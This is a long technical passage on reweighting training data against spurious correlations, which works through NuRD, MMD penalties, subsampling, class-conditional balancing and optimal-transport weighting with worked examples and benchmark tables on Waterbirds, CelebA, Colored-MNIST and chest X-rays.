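Choices such as when to stop training should also be made on weighted data, because validation on unweighted data favors the wrong model. On unweighted held-out photographs of the half-hidden birds, a model that follows the background is 90% accurate and one that uses shape is 75% accurate. With correct weights, the background model's accuracy falls to 50%, while the shape model's stays at 75%. Puli and colleagues therefore hold out 20% of the training data, weight it, and choose the model with the best value of their training objective on it.

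Weighted scores are noisy. With 200 held-out photographs, a weighted accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points when the nuisance matches the label in 90% of photographs, and about 15 points when it matches in 99%.

The held-out photographs also need good weights of their own. With the partly memorised weights from earlier, the predictor that uses the background scores 79% and still beats the one that uses shape.

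The weights for training and validation need not be the same, because shrinking the training weights can reduce noise by more than it adds bias. Holstege and colleagues therefore tune each group's training weight. They train a model, measure its loss on held-out data weighted by the exact ratio, adjust the training weights to reduce that loss, and repeat. Across five reweighting methods and three datasets, this significantly improved the target accuracy measure in 12 of 15 cases (at the 10% level). On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the gain was largest when they used about 10% of the data. It was smaller at 5%, probably because the validation set was then too small to tune on.

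### How a predictor can ignore correct weights

Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weights may not change what the predictor learns, though we have assumed so far that they do. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, they trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs in 10,000 small images, with weight ratios between the classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that number had no clear relation to the weights.

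Networks trained with different data weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks trained with the same data weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%. The first figure is probably higher partly because it compares majority votes over nine runs. The data weights therefore seem to have mattered no more than the random starting point.

The explanation comes from a result about linear models that Byrd and Lipton credit to Soudry and colleagues. The label is +1 or −1, and an example's margin m is its label times the predictor's output, so m is positive when the prediction is correct. The weighted log loss is the sum of w · log(1 + e^(−m)).

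1. Suppose some linear predictor classifies every training example correctly, in which case the data are called separable. Doubling its coefficients doubles every margin and reduces every term of the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum. It approaches zero as the coefficients grow, whatever the weights.
2. Scaling the coefficients doesn't change which label the predictor chooses, so only their direction matters. Write each margin as c · m, where c is the overall size of the coefficients and m depends only on their direction.
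3. When c is large, each term is close to w · e^(−cm), which equals e^(−(cm − log w)). A weight therefore acts like a fixed shift in the margin. Weights of 5 and 0.556 differ by a shift of log 9 = 2.2, while the differences between margins grow in proportion to c.
4. Eventually the examples with the smallest m dominate the loss. Gradient descent turns towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, and this depends only on where the examples lie.

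For example, suppose the data has two points with different labels, one at x = 1 with weight 5 and one at x = −1 with weight 0.556. With equal weights, the best boundary for a predictor ax + b is at zero. With these weights, it is at −0.22 when a = 5, at −0.11 when a = 10 and at −0.011 when a = 100. The gradient shrinks exponentially as a grows, so a increases only logarithmically with the number of steps, and the weights lose their effect slowly.

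This fits Byrd and Lipton's observation that their networks' predictions began to converge long after training accuracy had reached 100%. For a language model trained to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to lose their effect, although people usually fine-tune such a model for three or four. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the phenomenon formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

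### Why the predictor then relies on the background

Ignoring the weights can do harm because the max-margin predictor may not use the bird's shape. In a small example, each of the 1,000 photographs of half-hidden birds has a unique speck, as in the earlier model of memorisation. The predictor has a coefficient s for shape, a coefficient β for background and one for each speck. Maximising the smallest margin for a given size of coefficients is equivalent to minimising the sum of squared coefficients while giving every photograph a margin of at least 1.

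Each speck has to supply whatever margin shape and background leave missing. Because there are many photographs, the cost comes almost entirely from the specks, so the problem is to minimise the average of (1 − s · S − β · B)². Here S is +1 if the shape indicates the right bird and −1 otherwise, and B is the same for the background. The average of S is 0.5, of B 0.8 and of their product 0.4, which gives two equations:

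s + 0.4β = 0.5 and 0.4s + β = 0.8

The solution is s = 0.21 and β = 0.71, and it does not depend on the weights. A new photograph has a new speck, so the predictor follows the background whenever the two clues disagree, just like the ERM predictor.

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to a bias towards memorising as few examples as possible. A predictor that relies on the background has to memorise only the 100 mismatched birds, while one that relies on shape has to memorise the 250 whose shape is misleading. The paper proves that, with enough extra features for memorising, the weighted predictor misclassifies at least two thirds of examples from the worst group. The theorem assumes that at least 99.95% of training examples are matched and that the spurious feature is much less noisy than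 the real one.

In their experiments, the problem also appeared with weaker correlations. On Waterbirds, they trained weighted logistic regression on varying numbers of random features. With 90 features, too few to fit the training data exactly, the worst-group error was 26.6%, while models with zero training error had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

Sagawa and colleagues found that subsampling works much better than weighting for large models. Subsampling removes photographs from the larger cells until all cells are the same size, which in the running example leaves 50 in each. The averages of B and of S times B are then zero, so the same calculation gives s = 0.5 and β = 0. On CelebA, subsampling kept only 3.4% of the data, but a large model trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best model trained on all the data with weights. Drawing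 photographs with replacement does not have this effect in the long run, because a second copy of a photograph adds no new constraint on the margins.

Subsampling by cell is impossible when every image border is unique. One could instead keep each photograph with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. For the birds, this keeps all 100 mismatched photographs and about 100 of the 900 matched ones. But if a single weight were mistakenly estimated as 500, this method would discard about 99% of the mismatched photographs and almost all of the matched ones.

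### Making the weights count

Weight decay restores the effect of the weights by stopping the coefficients from growing without limit. The table shows results for the half-hidden birds with correctly weighted photographs and a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared coefficients added to the training loss. The ideal coefficients are log 3 = 1.10 for shape and 0 for background.

| λ | Shape coefficient | Background coefficient | Log loss on new balanced photographs | Accuracy at 10% match |
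|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.04 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 1.76 | 0.82 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1.71 | 3.08 | 1.23 | 10% |

The same correct weights can give a good predictor or a useless one, depending on λ. Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay restored some of the effect of the weights but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They argue that dropout failed because it does not penalise large coefficients. A residual network with batch normalisation also kept some of the effect after 1,000 epochs, but they could not determine why. They ask how to choose the amount of weight decay when it also controls how much effect the weights have. The weighted held-out loss is a reasonable criterion, since in the table it is lowest at λ = 10.

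Stopping training early can also work. If all coefficients start at zero, the weighted matched and mismatched photographs have equal and opposite effects on the background coefficient, so the first step changes only the shape coefficient. Without weights, the first step changes the background coefficient more than the shape coefficient. Later, the large weights make the network memorise the mismatched photographs faster. Their effect then weakens, and the background coefficient starts to rise.

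*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) uses a simplified model of large networks to capture these early effects of reweighting. Puli and colleagues trained the predictor in their bird experiment for only five epochs, which may have helped the weights take effect, though they did not test this.

A third approach is to retrain only the last layer. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a version that trains the whole network by ERM, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on separate, group-balanced data. This works because ERM often learns the features of the bird even when its predictions rely on the background. LaBonte and Muthukumar found a possible reason in their simulations. When the share of exceptions stayed constant, separate parts of the network learned the true rule and the shortcut,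 so a new last layer could give more weight to the part that learned the true rule.

Training only the last layer reduces the capacity to memorise, but the model can still do it. The last layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 features, enough to fit almost any labels for 1,000 photographs. Holstege and colleagues therefore retrain the last layer with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. The photographs should also be new to the network, because its features may already separate those it trained on.

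### Features that mix label and nuisance

A predictor can fail even if it makes full use of correct weights. Weighting removes the predictive value of features that depend only on the nuisance, but some features, such as the contrast between a bird and its background, depend on both the nuisance and the label. If waterbirds tend to be pale, contrast can help identify them on balanced data, but whether high contrast indicates a waterbird depends on how bright the backgrounds are.

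Puli and colleagues illustrate this with a family of normal distributions. The label y has mean 0 and variance 1, and the nuisance is z = a · y + noise, with noise variance 0.5. The covariates are

x₁ = y − z + noise (variance 1.5)

x₂ = y + z + noise (variance 0.5)

Only a differs between members of the family, and a = 0 is the balanced case.

1. On balanced data, x₁ and x₂ each equal y plus noise. The noise variances, including the part from z, are 2 and 1. Their covariance is −0.5, because the noise in z enters x₁ and x₂ with opposite signs.
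2. The best prediction of y is therefore (6x₁ + 10x₂)/23, with variance 7/23.
3. On another member of the family, x₁ contains (1 − a) · y and x₂ contains (1 + a) · y. The average squared error of the same prediction is [(7 − 4a)² + 112]/529.
4. The average gain in log-likelihood over ignoring x is then 0.747 − (7 − 4a)²/322.

The gain is negative when a is below about −2.1 or above about 5.6. The paper's appendix gives these thresholds as −1 and 5, but the formula it derives gives −1.6 and 5.6. That formula is also wrong, because it assumes that the noise in x₁ and x₂ is independent, when both contain the noise in z. The conclusion still holds, because the predictor fitted to perfectly balanced data does worse than one that ignores x on infinitely many members of the family.

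In the sum x₁ + x₂, z cancels, leaving 2y plus noise with variance 2. The best prediction from the sum is (x₁ + x₂)/3, and its gain is ½ log 3 = 0.55 for every a.

| a | Gain from using x₁ and x₂ | Gain from using x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.37 | 0.55 |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 6 | −0.15 | 0.55 |

At a = 0, the safe predictor is only slightly worse than the unsafe one. Weighted training and validation both use balanced data, so they would favour the unsafe predictor.

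### NuRD's distillation step

Knowing z would help a predictor that has both x₁ and x₂, because it could add z to x₁ and subtract it from x₂, but would not help one that has only the sum x₁ + x₂. Puli and colleagues use this difference as a criterion. They call a representation r(x), the summary of the input that the predictor uses, "uncorrelating" if y and z are independent given r(x) in the nuisance-randomised distribution q.

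For such a representation, the prediction is the same whatever value z takes:

q(y|r) = q(y|r, z) = p(y) · p(r|y, z) / [the average of p(r|y′, z) over labels y′]

The right side contains only quantities that all members of the family share. Puli and colleagues show that the gain over ignoring x is then an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure the difference between distributions and are never negative. Predicting from an uncorrelating representation therefore works at least as well as predicting from the label frequencies alone on every member.

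Their main theorem is about which uncorrelating representation is best. Suppose one of them, r*, contains so much about the label that, once r* and z are known, no other uncorrelating representation adds anything. In a photograph of a cow or a penguin, r* could be the animal cut out from its background. The theorem has three parts:

- r* does at least as well as every other uncorrelating representation on every member of the family.
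- r* has the most mutual information with the label under q. (Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and is zero only if they are independent.)
- Any uncorrelating representation with equally much information about the label performs equally well on every member.

So one can find the best representation using balanced data alone, by choosing the uncorrelating representation with the most information about the label. The theorem assumes that r* exists, that the weights are exact, and that data is unlimited.

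The obvious objective would reward accurate predictions and penalise the mutual information between y and z given r(x). But training can get stuck. In the example above, x₂ − x₁ depends only on z and noise, so it is uncorrelating but useless for predicting y. Puli and colleagues show that it is a local optimum when the penalty is strong. NuRD's second step, distillation, therefore uses a stricter penalty:

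maximise the average of log p(y|r(x)) − λ · I([y, r(x)]; z)

Both terms are computed on the weighted data. The mutual information I([y, r(x)]; z) between the nuisance and the pair of label and representation is zero only if that pair is independent of z, which rules out x₂ − x₁. Among representations that meet this condition, the one with the most information about the label is again best on every member of the family.

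A network called the critic estimates the mutual information. It is trained to distinguish real triples of label, representation and nuisance from shuffled triples, whose nuisance comes from another photograph chosen at random. The estimate is the average log odds the critic gives to real triples being real. For example, if a representation reveals the background perfectly, that background matches z in all real triples and in half of the shuffled ones. The correct odds for a matching triple are then 2 to 1, so the estimate is log 2 = 0.69. Training alternates between updating the critic and updating the predictor, because the correct odds change with the representation. A critic that is too weak or has trained too little will miss some of the dependence.

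Puli and colleagues set λ to 1 in all their experiments. For other tasks, they recommend the largest λ at which training is stable across random seeds and the validation loss stays clearly better than that of a predictor that ignores x. If λ is too large, the predictor can satisfy the penalty by ignoring x.

The stricter condition can also rule out useful representations. Suppose a clue matches the label 90% of the time on half of the backgrounds and 50% of the time on the rest, and the photograph shows which kind of background it has. On balanced data, the best predictor uses the clue where it is reliable and has an average log loss of 0.51. Puli and colleagues prove that such a predictor is uncorrelating but violates the stricter condition. A representation that satisfies the stricter condition must relate to the label in the same way on both kinds of background. Because the photograph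 contains no information about the label on one kind, no useful representation qualifies, and the log loss is 0.69, the same as guessing.

### The maximum mean discrepancy penalty

For a nuisance with two values, Makar and colleagues use a penalty that needs no critic. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is the largest difference between their averages of any function in a chosen class. With the class that Makar and colleagues choose, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. They apply it to the representations φ(x) of photographs with each kind of background and minimise

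the sum of u · loss + α · MMD²(φ on water, φ on land)

where u is the importance weight. To estimate MMD², they use a similarity function that is close to 1 for nearby representations and close to 0 for distant ones. They add the weighted average similarity between pairs of water photographs to that between pairs of land photographs, then subtract twice the average similarity between water and land photographs. If φ takes only two values, the result is proportional to the squared difference in how often each value occurs on the two backgrounds.

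Makar and colleagues prove that if the MMD is at most τ under the balanced distribution, the expected loss on any member of the family is less than 2τ above the balanced loss. The factor of 2 arises because moving to another member changes only how often each label appears on each background, which can raise the loss by at most τ for each of the two labels.

The guarantee requires φ(x) to determine the label exactly, along with a technical condition on the class of functions. It therefore doesn't cover the half-hidden birds or the clue that is reliable on only half of the backgrounds. The penalty fails for that clue. With balanced labels, the clue takes each value half of the time on both kinds of background, so its MMD is zero even though its accuracy varies between members. NuRD's penalty includes the label and would detect that variation.

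Under the assumptions of Makar and colleagues, the penalty allows the best predictor, because the part of the image that the label affects is independent of the nuisance in balanced data. The penalty excludes many other predictors, which reduces the noise that weighting adds. In a linear model, for example, it limits the coefficients along the direction in which the average image differs between backgrounds. Makar and colleagues choose α and the width of the similarity function with the held-out test described earlier.

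### How bad weights affect the penalties

Neither penalty protects against bad weights, because both use the same weights as the loss. Without weights, the MMD penalty discourages the predictor from using the bird itself. In the raw data, the shape of a half-hidden bird indicates "waterbird" in 70% of photographs on water and 30% of those on land, because most birds on water are waterbirds. With correct weights, both figures are 50%. Makar and colleagues prove that the unweighted penalty leads to a biased predictor. Without weights, a large α could make the predictor discard shape altogether.

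NuRD's penalty fails differently. The mutual information splits into two parts:

I([y, r]; z) = I(y; z) + I(r; z | y)

The first part is zero with correct weights and 0.37 with fully memorised weights. That 0.37 is the same for every representation, so it doesn't discourage the use of shape. The second part still penalises the use of the background, but the predictor now gains accuracy by using it. The table gives the log loss plus the penalty (lower is better) for three representations of the half-hidden birds, with λ = 1.

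| Representation | Correct weights | Fully memorised weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.56 + 0 = 0.56 | 0.56 + 0.37 = 0.93 |
| Shape and background | 0.56 + 0.69 = 1.26 | 0.28 + 0.69 = 0.97 |
| The bird that both clues indicate, or "disagree" | 0.63 + 0.41 = 1.04 | 0.32 + 0.52 = 0.84 |

With correct weights, shape alone is by far the best representation. With memorised weights, the best is the third representation, which uses the background. When the background matches the bird only 10% of the time, its log loss is 1.24, much worse than the 0.69 from ignoring the picture. Raising λ above about 1.6 would make shape alone better than this representation. But the held-out objective uses the same bad weights, so it doesn't show that λ is too small.

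## What the tests found, and how other remedies compare

Puli and colleagues tested NuRD, with cross-fitted weights and the independence penalty, on four tasks. For each task, they trained on data with a strong relation between label and nuisance and tested on data where that relation was reversed. They compared NuRD only with ERM, because the other methods they considered required several training environments or a nuisance with few values. The table gives mean accuracy over ten random seeds. "Balanced" means held-out training data weighted by NuRD, and the last column is for a reference predictor that does not rely on the nuisance.

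| Task | Training, test examples | ERM, training | ERM, test | NuRD, training | NuRD, balanced | NuRD, test | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians | 10,000, 2,000 | 84% | 39% | 71% | 66% | 58% | 62% |
| Colored-MNIST | 4,851, 4,945 | 90% | 10% | 75% | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 3,510, 400 | 91% | 66% | 85% | 81% | 83% | 90% |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 12,446, 400 | 89% | 37% | 75% | 68% | 61% | none |

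NuRD beat ERM on every reversed test set, by 17 to 65 points. A predictor that ignores the nuisance should score about the same in all three NuRD columns. That holds on Colored-MNIST and roughly on Waterbirds. On the other two tasks, accuracy is 13 or 14 points lower on the reversed distribution than on the training distribution, so those predictors still used the nuisance.

### The four tasks

In the Gaussian task, the label y is 0 or 1 and the nuisance z is normal with variance 1. Its mean is a when y = 1 and −a when y = 0, with a = 0.5 in training and −0.9 in the test. The covariates are

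x₁ = y − z + noise (variance 9)

x₂ = y + z + noise (variance 0.01)

x₁ and x₂ each mix the label with the nuisance z, so balancing the data is not enough to make the predictor safe. Their sum, x₁ + x₂, cancels z, and Puli and colleagues prove that it is the best linear representation that meets their criterion. The accuracy of each ideal linear predictor can be calculated from the normal distribution if the balanced z is also treated as normal.

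| Predictor | Training | Balanced | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the training data | 85% | 70% | 39% |
| Best for exactly balanced data | 84% | 71% | 46% |
| Based on x₁ + x₂ | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| NuRD, as measured | 71% | 66% | 58% |

ERM's accuracies of 84% and 39% are almost exactly what the best predictor for the training data would get. Perfect weights without a penalty would raise the test accuracy only to about 46%, which is worse than guessing. Most of NuRD's gain on this task therefore probably comes from the penalty.

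Colored-MNIST is the easiest task for reweighting. The nuisance is the brightest pixel, which is in effect the digit's colour, red or green. A weight model can't memorise individual labels from two colours, and colour and shape are separate features, so correct weights should be enough. NuRD reached 75% accuracy, the highest possible from the digit's shape alone.

The bird photographs are a harder test of weight estimation because the nuisance is the border of the image and every border is unique. Without any background labels, NuRD closed 17 points of the 24-point gap between ERM and the reference predictor.

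In the X-ray training data, 90% of the pneumonia images came from the MIMIC collection and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert, and the test set reversed these shares. Puli and colleagues could not build a reference predictor, because that would require knowing everything that links the diagnosis to the image. Departments within one hospital may use different scanners, and neither collection records this. NuRD's 61% accuracy is better than guessing, unlike ERM's 37%, but Puli and colleagues say both are too low for clinical use.

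### Other test sets, borders and penalties

Puli and colleagues also tested the bird and X-ray predictors on intermediate test sets, where the nuisance matched the label in 50% or 30% of the images. As that share decreased, ERM's accuracy fell quickly. NuRD's changed much less, which would not happen if it had only learned to reverse the training relation.

Doubling the border's width changed NuRD's test accuracy on the birds from 83% to 81%, a difference within the noise.

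Cropping out the border, which can reveal the nuisance, did not help ERM. Its test accuracy on cropped images was 65% for the birds and 39% for the X-rays, compared with 66% and 37% on whole images. Cropped images can still reveal the nuisance, because some water remains around a bird and a scanner affects the whole X-ray.

In another test, background and bird were independent in both training and test data, and NuRD received a constant in place of the nuisance. It reached 88% accuracy, compared with 89% for ERM, so NuRD's additional steps did little harm. But a constant nuisance makes all the weights equal, so this test doesn't measure how much noisy weights reduce accuracy.

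Raising the penalty's strength λ from 1 to 5 made training unstable. A few runs ended near 50% accuracy or with a large remaining dependence on the nuisance. With runs that had a large validation loss excluded, accuracy fell from 83% to 76% on the birds and rose from 58% to 61% on the Gaussians. The Gaussian result fits the calculation above, since a stronger penalty should bring the predictor closer to x₁ + x₂.

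### Weights and penalty tested separately

Makar and colleagues ran the comparison that is missing from the NuRD experiments. They computed the weights by counting, so they needed no cross-fitting.

In the medical task, a network had to recognise pneumonia in CheXpert X-rays, and the nuisance was the patient's sex. The training data were sampled so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia, which made 30% of patients overall. The weights are 0.33 for women with pneumonia, 7 for women without it, 3 for men with it and 0.78 for men without it, and the effective sample size is 43% of the actual one. In the shifted test data, half of each sex had pneumonia. The table gives the AUC averaged over five simulations, with standard errors in brackets.

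| Training method | Shifted test data | Test data like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Neither weights nor penalty | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.71 (0.063) |
| Weights only | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.86 (0.010) |
| Penalty only | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.75 (0.033) |
| Weights and penalty | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.85 (0.007) |
| Penalty within each label, no weights | 0.71 (0.024) | 0.73 (0.050) |

Using the weights and the penalty together worked best on the shifted data, and the improvement over using either one alone was much larger than the noise. It is less certain that weights alone improve on ordinary training, because the results of ordinary training varied so much between simulations.

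The unweighted baseline also looks poorly trained. On data like the training data, it reached an AUC of only 0.71, while ranking patients by sex alone would give 0.86, because 75% of the patients with pneumonia are women, compared with 3.6% of those without it. A network trained by ERM should have matched that ranking, so part of the apparent gain from weighting may reflect better training.

With weights alone, the AUC fell by 0.17 between the two test sets, so the network still relied on sex-related features. Makar and colleagues emphasise the noise that weighting adds, but the same pattern would appear if the example weights gradually lost their effect on a large network, as in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

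The last row of the table shows an alternative to weighting, a penalty on differences between the network's representations of men and women, computed separately for patients with and without pneumonia. Among patients with the same label, features of the disease alone should not depend on sex, however the data were sampled, so this penalty needs no weights. Makar and colleagues suspect that it did worse because it splits each training batch into four groups, which makes the penalty hard to estimate.

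Their bird experiments, with 20 simulations and a 90% match in training, gave a similar ranking. The combined method was the most robust far from the training distribution, and weighting alone was the best of the methods without an MMD penalty. In a comparison of variants, using weights in training as well as the penalty gave the largest improvement. The unweighted penalty gave a fairly stable but inaccurate predictor, as expected, because it tends to penalise the bird's own features.

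The penalty also helped when the training photographs were already balanced, because it limited how much the network could fit to noise. But this result depended on backgrounds that Makar and colleagues had selected because they were easy to recognise. With the full set, no method was clearly best.

### What the experiments leave open

These experiments constructed every shift by simulating, pasting or resampling. When birds are pasted onto backgrounds, the assumption that p(x|y, z) stays fixed holds almost by design. The X-ray tests change the proportions of hospitals or sexes already in the training data, but a new hospital can differ in ways that balancing the old ones cannot correct, as the data of Zech and colleagues showed.

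Two of the NuRD test sets have only 400 images. For a single predictor, this gives a standard error of about 2 points at 83% accuracy and 2.4 points at 61%. The gains over ERM are far larger, but comparisons such as 83% against 81% are uninformative. The bird test set also contains about 40 photographs whose background matches the bird, so its overall accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy on that group.

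A larger gap is that nobody has measured how much the weights alone contribute when they are hardest to estimate, as when a network has to estimate them from image borders. Puli and colleagues changed the weights, the penalty and the cross-fitting together. Makar and colleagues separated the effects of the weights and the penalty, but only for nuisances where counting is enough to estimate the weights.

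### Generating balanced data

Puli and colleagues also tried to produce balanced data directly. Their generative version of NuRD has three steps:

1. Train a generative model of p(x|y, z) on the original data.
2. Draw a label and a nuisance independently, and generate an image for that pair.
3. Train the predictor on the generated images, with the same penalty as before.

This method needs no weights, so no single photograph can dominate the training loss. It can also generate any number of images of waterbirds on land, but it has to learn what they look like from the same few photographs that reweighting would rely on.

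| Task | Accuracy on generated images | Accuracy on the reversed test set | Reweighting, same test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians | 67% | 58% | 58% |
| Colored-MNIST | 80% | 68% | 75% |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 90% | 41% | 61% |

Generation matched reweighting only on the Gaussians, where each example consists of two numbers. On the bird photographs, predictors trained on generated images did no better than chance on real ones, at every model size Puli and colleagues tried. They suggest that about 3,000 photographs were too few.

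The first column helps to explain the failures. A digit's shape determines the label only 75% of the time, so a score of 80% on generated digits means those images contained some other clue to the label. Puli and colleagues give two possible reasons for poor results. The generator's output may depend too little on the nuisance it is given, so the generated images can keep some of the original correlation. Or the images may be too unrealistic for the predictor's features to work on real ones.

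The bird and X-ray tests used VQ-VAE-2, a generator from 2019. Current generators produce much more realistic images, but realism alone doesn't solve the first problem, because a generator that draws convincing lakes behind most waterbirds regardless of the requested background still produces biased data.

### Subsampling

Subsampling requires a recorded nuisance with few values, but no generator or weights. In the running example, it keeps 200 photographs, while weighting all 1,000 gives an effective sample size of 360. With a 99% match, the figures are 20 and 40. Subsampling therefore uses only about half of the available information. However, weights can have no effect on a large network, while removing photographs still does, which explains why subsampling did better than weighting in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

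A method called DFR retrains only the last layer on balanced data. Throwing photographs away to balance the data then does less harm, because the rest of the network can still learn from all of them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists DFR's accuracy on the worst group when the balanced data come from the training set. It reached 90.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 62.6% for ERM, and 80.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.7% for ERM. On a version of Colored-MNIST it reached 59.8%, well below the 73.1% of GroupDRO, which trains the whole network. A new last layer can only use what the earlier layers have learned, and those layers may have learned colour much better than shape.

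### Balancing without nuisance labels

Some recent methods compute weights without a recorded nuisance or a border. Zhao, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*, aim to give the nuisance the same distribution in every class. The weight that achieves this is p(z)/p(z|y), which by Bayes' rule equals p(y)/p(y|z). They therefore target the same weights as NuRD, except that they also give all classes equal total weight.

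Their method, CCDB, has three stages:

1. Train a network on a random part of the data, typically 30% to 50%, with an extra term that pulls examples of the same class together. With less data, the network's features depend more on the shortcut, so these features serve as z.
2. Choose weights within each class so that the weighted mean and covariance of the features match those of the whole dataset.
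3. Train a new classifier on examples drawn in proportion to their weights.

If the only feature were a number, +1 for water and −1 for land, the mean for waterbirds would be 0.8 and the overall mean 0. Matching the means would require equal total weight on both backgrounds, so each mismatched photograph would get the usual 9 times the weight of a matched one. With richer features, two classes can have the same mean and covariance but different mixtures of backgrounds, so some dependence can remain.

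Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, address this with a version, FG-CCDB, that replaces the means and covariances with counts. They train a network on 10% of the data, keep the half of each class that it classifies most confidently, and train a new network on those examples. Repeating this step removes most of the exceptions to the shortcut, so the final network relies heavily on it. FG-CCDB then uses that network's predicted class as the nuisance value and computes the weights from the counts of each combination of predicted and true class.

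The table gives the worst-group accuracy that Zhao and Zhang report. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the nuisance is the mention of groups such as religions.

| Method | Nuisance labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 72.6% | 47.2% | 66.7% |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 73.7% |
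| DFR | Training and validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| CCDB | None | 90.5% | 85.3% | 75.0% |
| FG-CCDB | None | 90.6% | 89.2% | 78.5% |

These figures are not comparable with NuRD's 83% on birds, which is an average over a different test set.

The new methods compared best with methods that use nuisance labels on tasks with many classes and very few exceptions to the spurious correlation. In a ten-class version of Colored-MNIST where only 0.5% of the training digits had an unusual colour, ERM reached 35% accuracy on balanced test data, GroupDRO 63%, CCDB 83% and FG-CCDB 89%. On UrbanCars, accuracy fell by 69 points for ERM, 16 for GroupDRO and 5 for FG-CCDB when both the background and the nearby object were unusual.

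It is less clear that accurate weights produced these results. At its usual setting, CCDB limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights in a class to about 55. If the unusual colours in the ten-class digits are spread evenly, the correct ratio is about 1,800. A ratio of 55 would leave at least 78% of the weight on digits with the usual colour, instead of the correct 10%. The best limit also depended on the strength of the correlation, which is unknown without nuisance labels.

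FG-CCDB, by contrast, overcorrects. Zhao and Zhang compute the correct weight for each cell, p(z)/p(z|y), and divide it by the number of examples in the cell to get the weight of each example. But the correct weight already accounts for the cell's size. In the running example, a matched photograph would get a weight of 0.556/450 and a mismatched one 5/50, which is 81 times as large instead of 9. The background would then match the bird in only 10% of the weighted data.

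Zhao and Zhang defend the stronger weights by arguing that equal weight isn't enough, because large groups are more varied than small ones. Stronger weights might also compensate for a network's tendency to ignore weights. Under either explanation, good accuracy on the worst group doesn't show that the weighted data are balanced.

These methods also assume, as XRM does, that the network relies more on the nuisance than on the real clue. Zhao and Zhang acknowledge that their method may fail when the biased network does not pick up the nuisance, and cite CelebA and CivilComments as datasets where the signal is weak. If the network instead learns the real clue first, the procedure will treat that clue as the nuisance and balance the data to remove its association with the label.

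### Optimal transport when labels are wrong

All the weights so far depend on the recorded labels being correct. Suppose someone flips 10% of the labels in the running example at random. Of the 450 waterbirds on water, 45 are now labelled "landbird", and 45 of the 50 real landbirds on water keep that label, so half of the photographs in this rare cell are mislabelled. Counting gives every photograph in the cell a weight of 0.5/0.18 = 2.78. Across the whole dataset, mislabelled photographs make up 10% of the examples but carry 26% of the weight.

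The weighted labels are still independent of the background, so a balance check would pass. Cross-fitting and calibration don't help either, because the probabilities are correct for the recorded labels.

Jo and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each training example with a small validation set that has correct labels and known groups. Their method, POTER, uses optimal transport, which measures the difference between two datasets by the least total movement needed to shift the weight of one onto the other. Movement is the amount of weight moved times the distance it moves. For two images, POTER uses the squared distance between their features in a pretrained network, and it moves weight only between examples with the same label.

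The validation examples form a reference distribution that gives most or all of its weight to the rare groups. For each training example i, the solution provides a number f_i, which indicates how much the total cost would rise if that example had slightly more weight. A low f_i means the example resembles the reference data. Jo and colleagues choose the weights w_i that minimise

Σ f_i · w_i + τ · KL(w‖uniform)

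The Kullback–Leibler term keeps the weights from concentrating on a few examples. Setting the derivative to zero, with the weights constrained to sum to one, gives w_i proportional to exp(−f_i/τ), so a larger τ makes the weights more equal.

A landbird photographed on land but mislabeled "waterbird" is compared with real waterbirds on land. It doesn't look much like them, so it gets a low weight. Photographs of waterbirds on open water also get low weights, while those with both land and water in the background get intermediate ones. On the Waterbirds dataset, weights averaged 6.3 and 10.2 for the two rare groups and 0.3 and 1.9 for the two common ones.

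The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after random label flips in the training data. KNN-RAD, a method designed for noisy labels, corrects them using each example's nearest neighbours before retraining the last layer.

| Labels flipped | GroupDRO | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 68.9% | 85.3% |

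With correct labels, the three methods performed about equally well. With 30% of labels flipped, POTER led KNN-RAD by 16 points on Waterbirds and by 8 on CelebA. The gap was even larger when only the rare groups had wrong labels. With 60% of those labels flipped, KNN-RAD fell to 7.5% on Waterbirds, while POTER kept 78.3%. KNN-RAD fell because most of a rare example's neighbours had the wrong label too.

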